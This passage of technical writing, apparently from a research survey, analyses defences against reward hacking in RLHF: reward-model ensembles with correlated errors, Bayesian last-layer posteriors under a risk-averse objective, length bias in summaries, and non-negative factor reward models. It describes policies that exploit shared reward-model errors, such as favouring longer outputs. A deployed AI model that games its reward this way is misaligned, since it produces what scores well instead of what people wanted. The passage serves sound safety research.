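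*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate at which averaging reward models reduces reward hacking, but adding models helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If the errors have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves 60% of a single model's error variance, and averaging infinitely many still leaves 50%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that disagreement between judges reveals their individual errors but not a shared one.

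### Bayesian last layers

Another option is to replace the ensemble with a posterior over the weights of the reward model's last layer, as Bayesian REX does. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a Gaussian approximation to such a posterior, with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The paper's own method guards against every weight vector within a fixed distance of the learned one, whereas the posterior allows more variation in directions that the data constrain less.

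This posterior would make BROIL's objective easy to compute. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference in last-layer features between the policy's responses and the reference model's. The margin is then Gaussian, and at α = 0.95 the objective is

$$m \cdot \Delta - 2.06\,(1-\lambda)\sqrt{\Delta^{\mathsf T} \Sigma\, \Delta}.$$

The second term penalizes the policy for departing from the reference model in directions where the reward is uncertain. Unlike the KL penalty, it does not penalize changes that leave the features the same.

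But it might not stop the summaries from growing. People slightly preferred longer summaries in the training data, so with enough comparisons a posterior could concentrate on rewards that favor length. Doubling $\Delta$ doubles both terms of the objective, so if a small increase in length looks worthwhile after the penalty for uncertainty, a larger increase in the same direction looks better still, and only the KL penalty limits it.

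Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to remove the bias that the reward models share. They model preferences with a small number of non-negative factors, which is meant to suppress false cues such as length and style. They report substantially less overoptimization and better performance on unfamiliar data than strong baselines. If the approach works, it lowers $B$, which changing λ or α cannot do.

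New comparisons can also expose an error that the reward models share, if they include responses that exploit it. Adding two rankings corrected the Breakout posterior in this way. For a language model, people would compare the current policy's long summaries or list-filled answers with ordinary ones, and developers would retrain the reward models before continuing fine-tuning.
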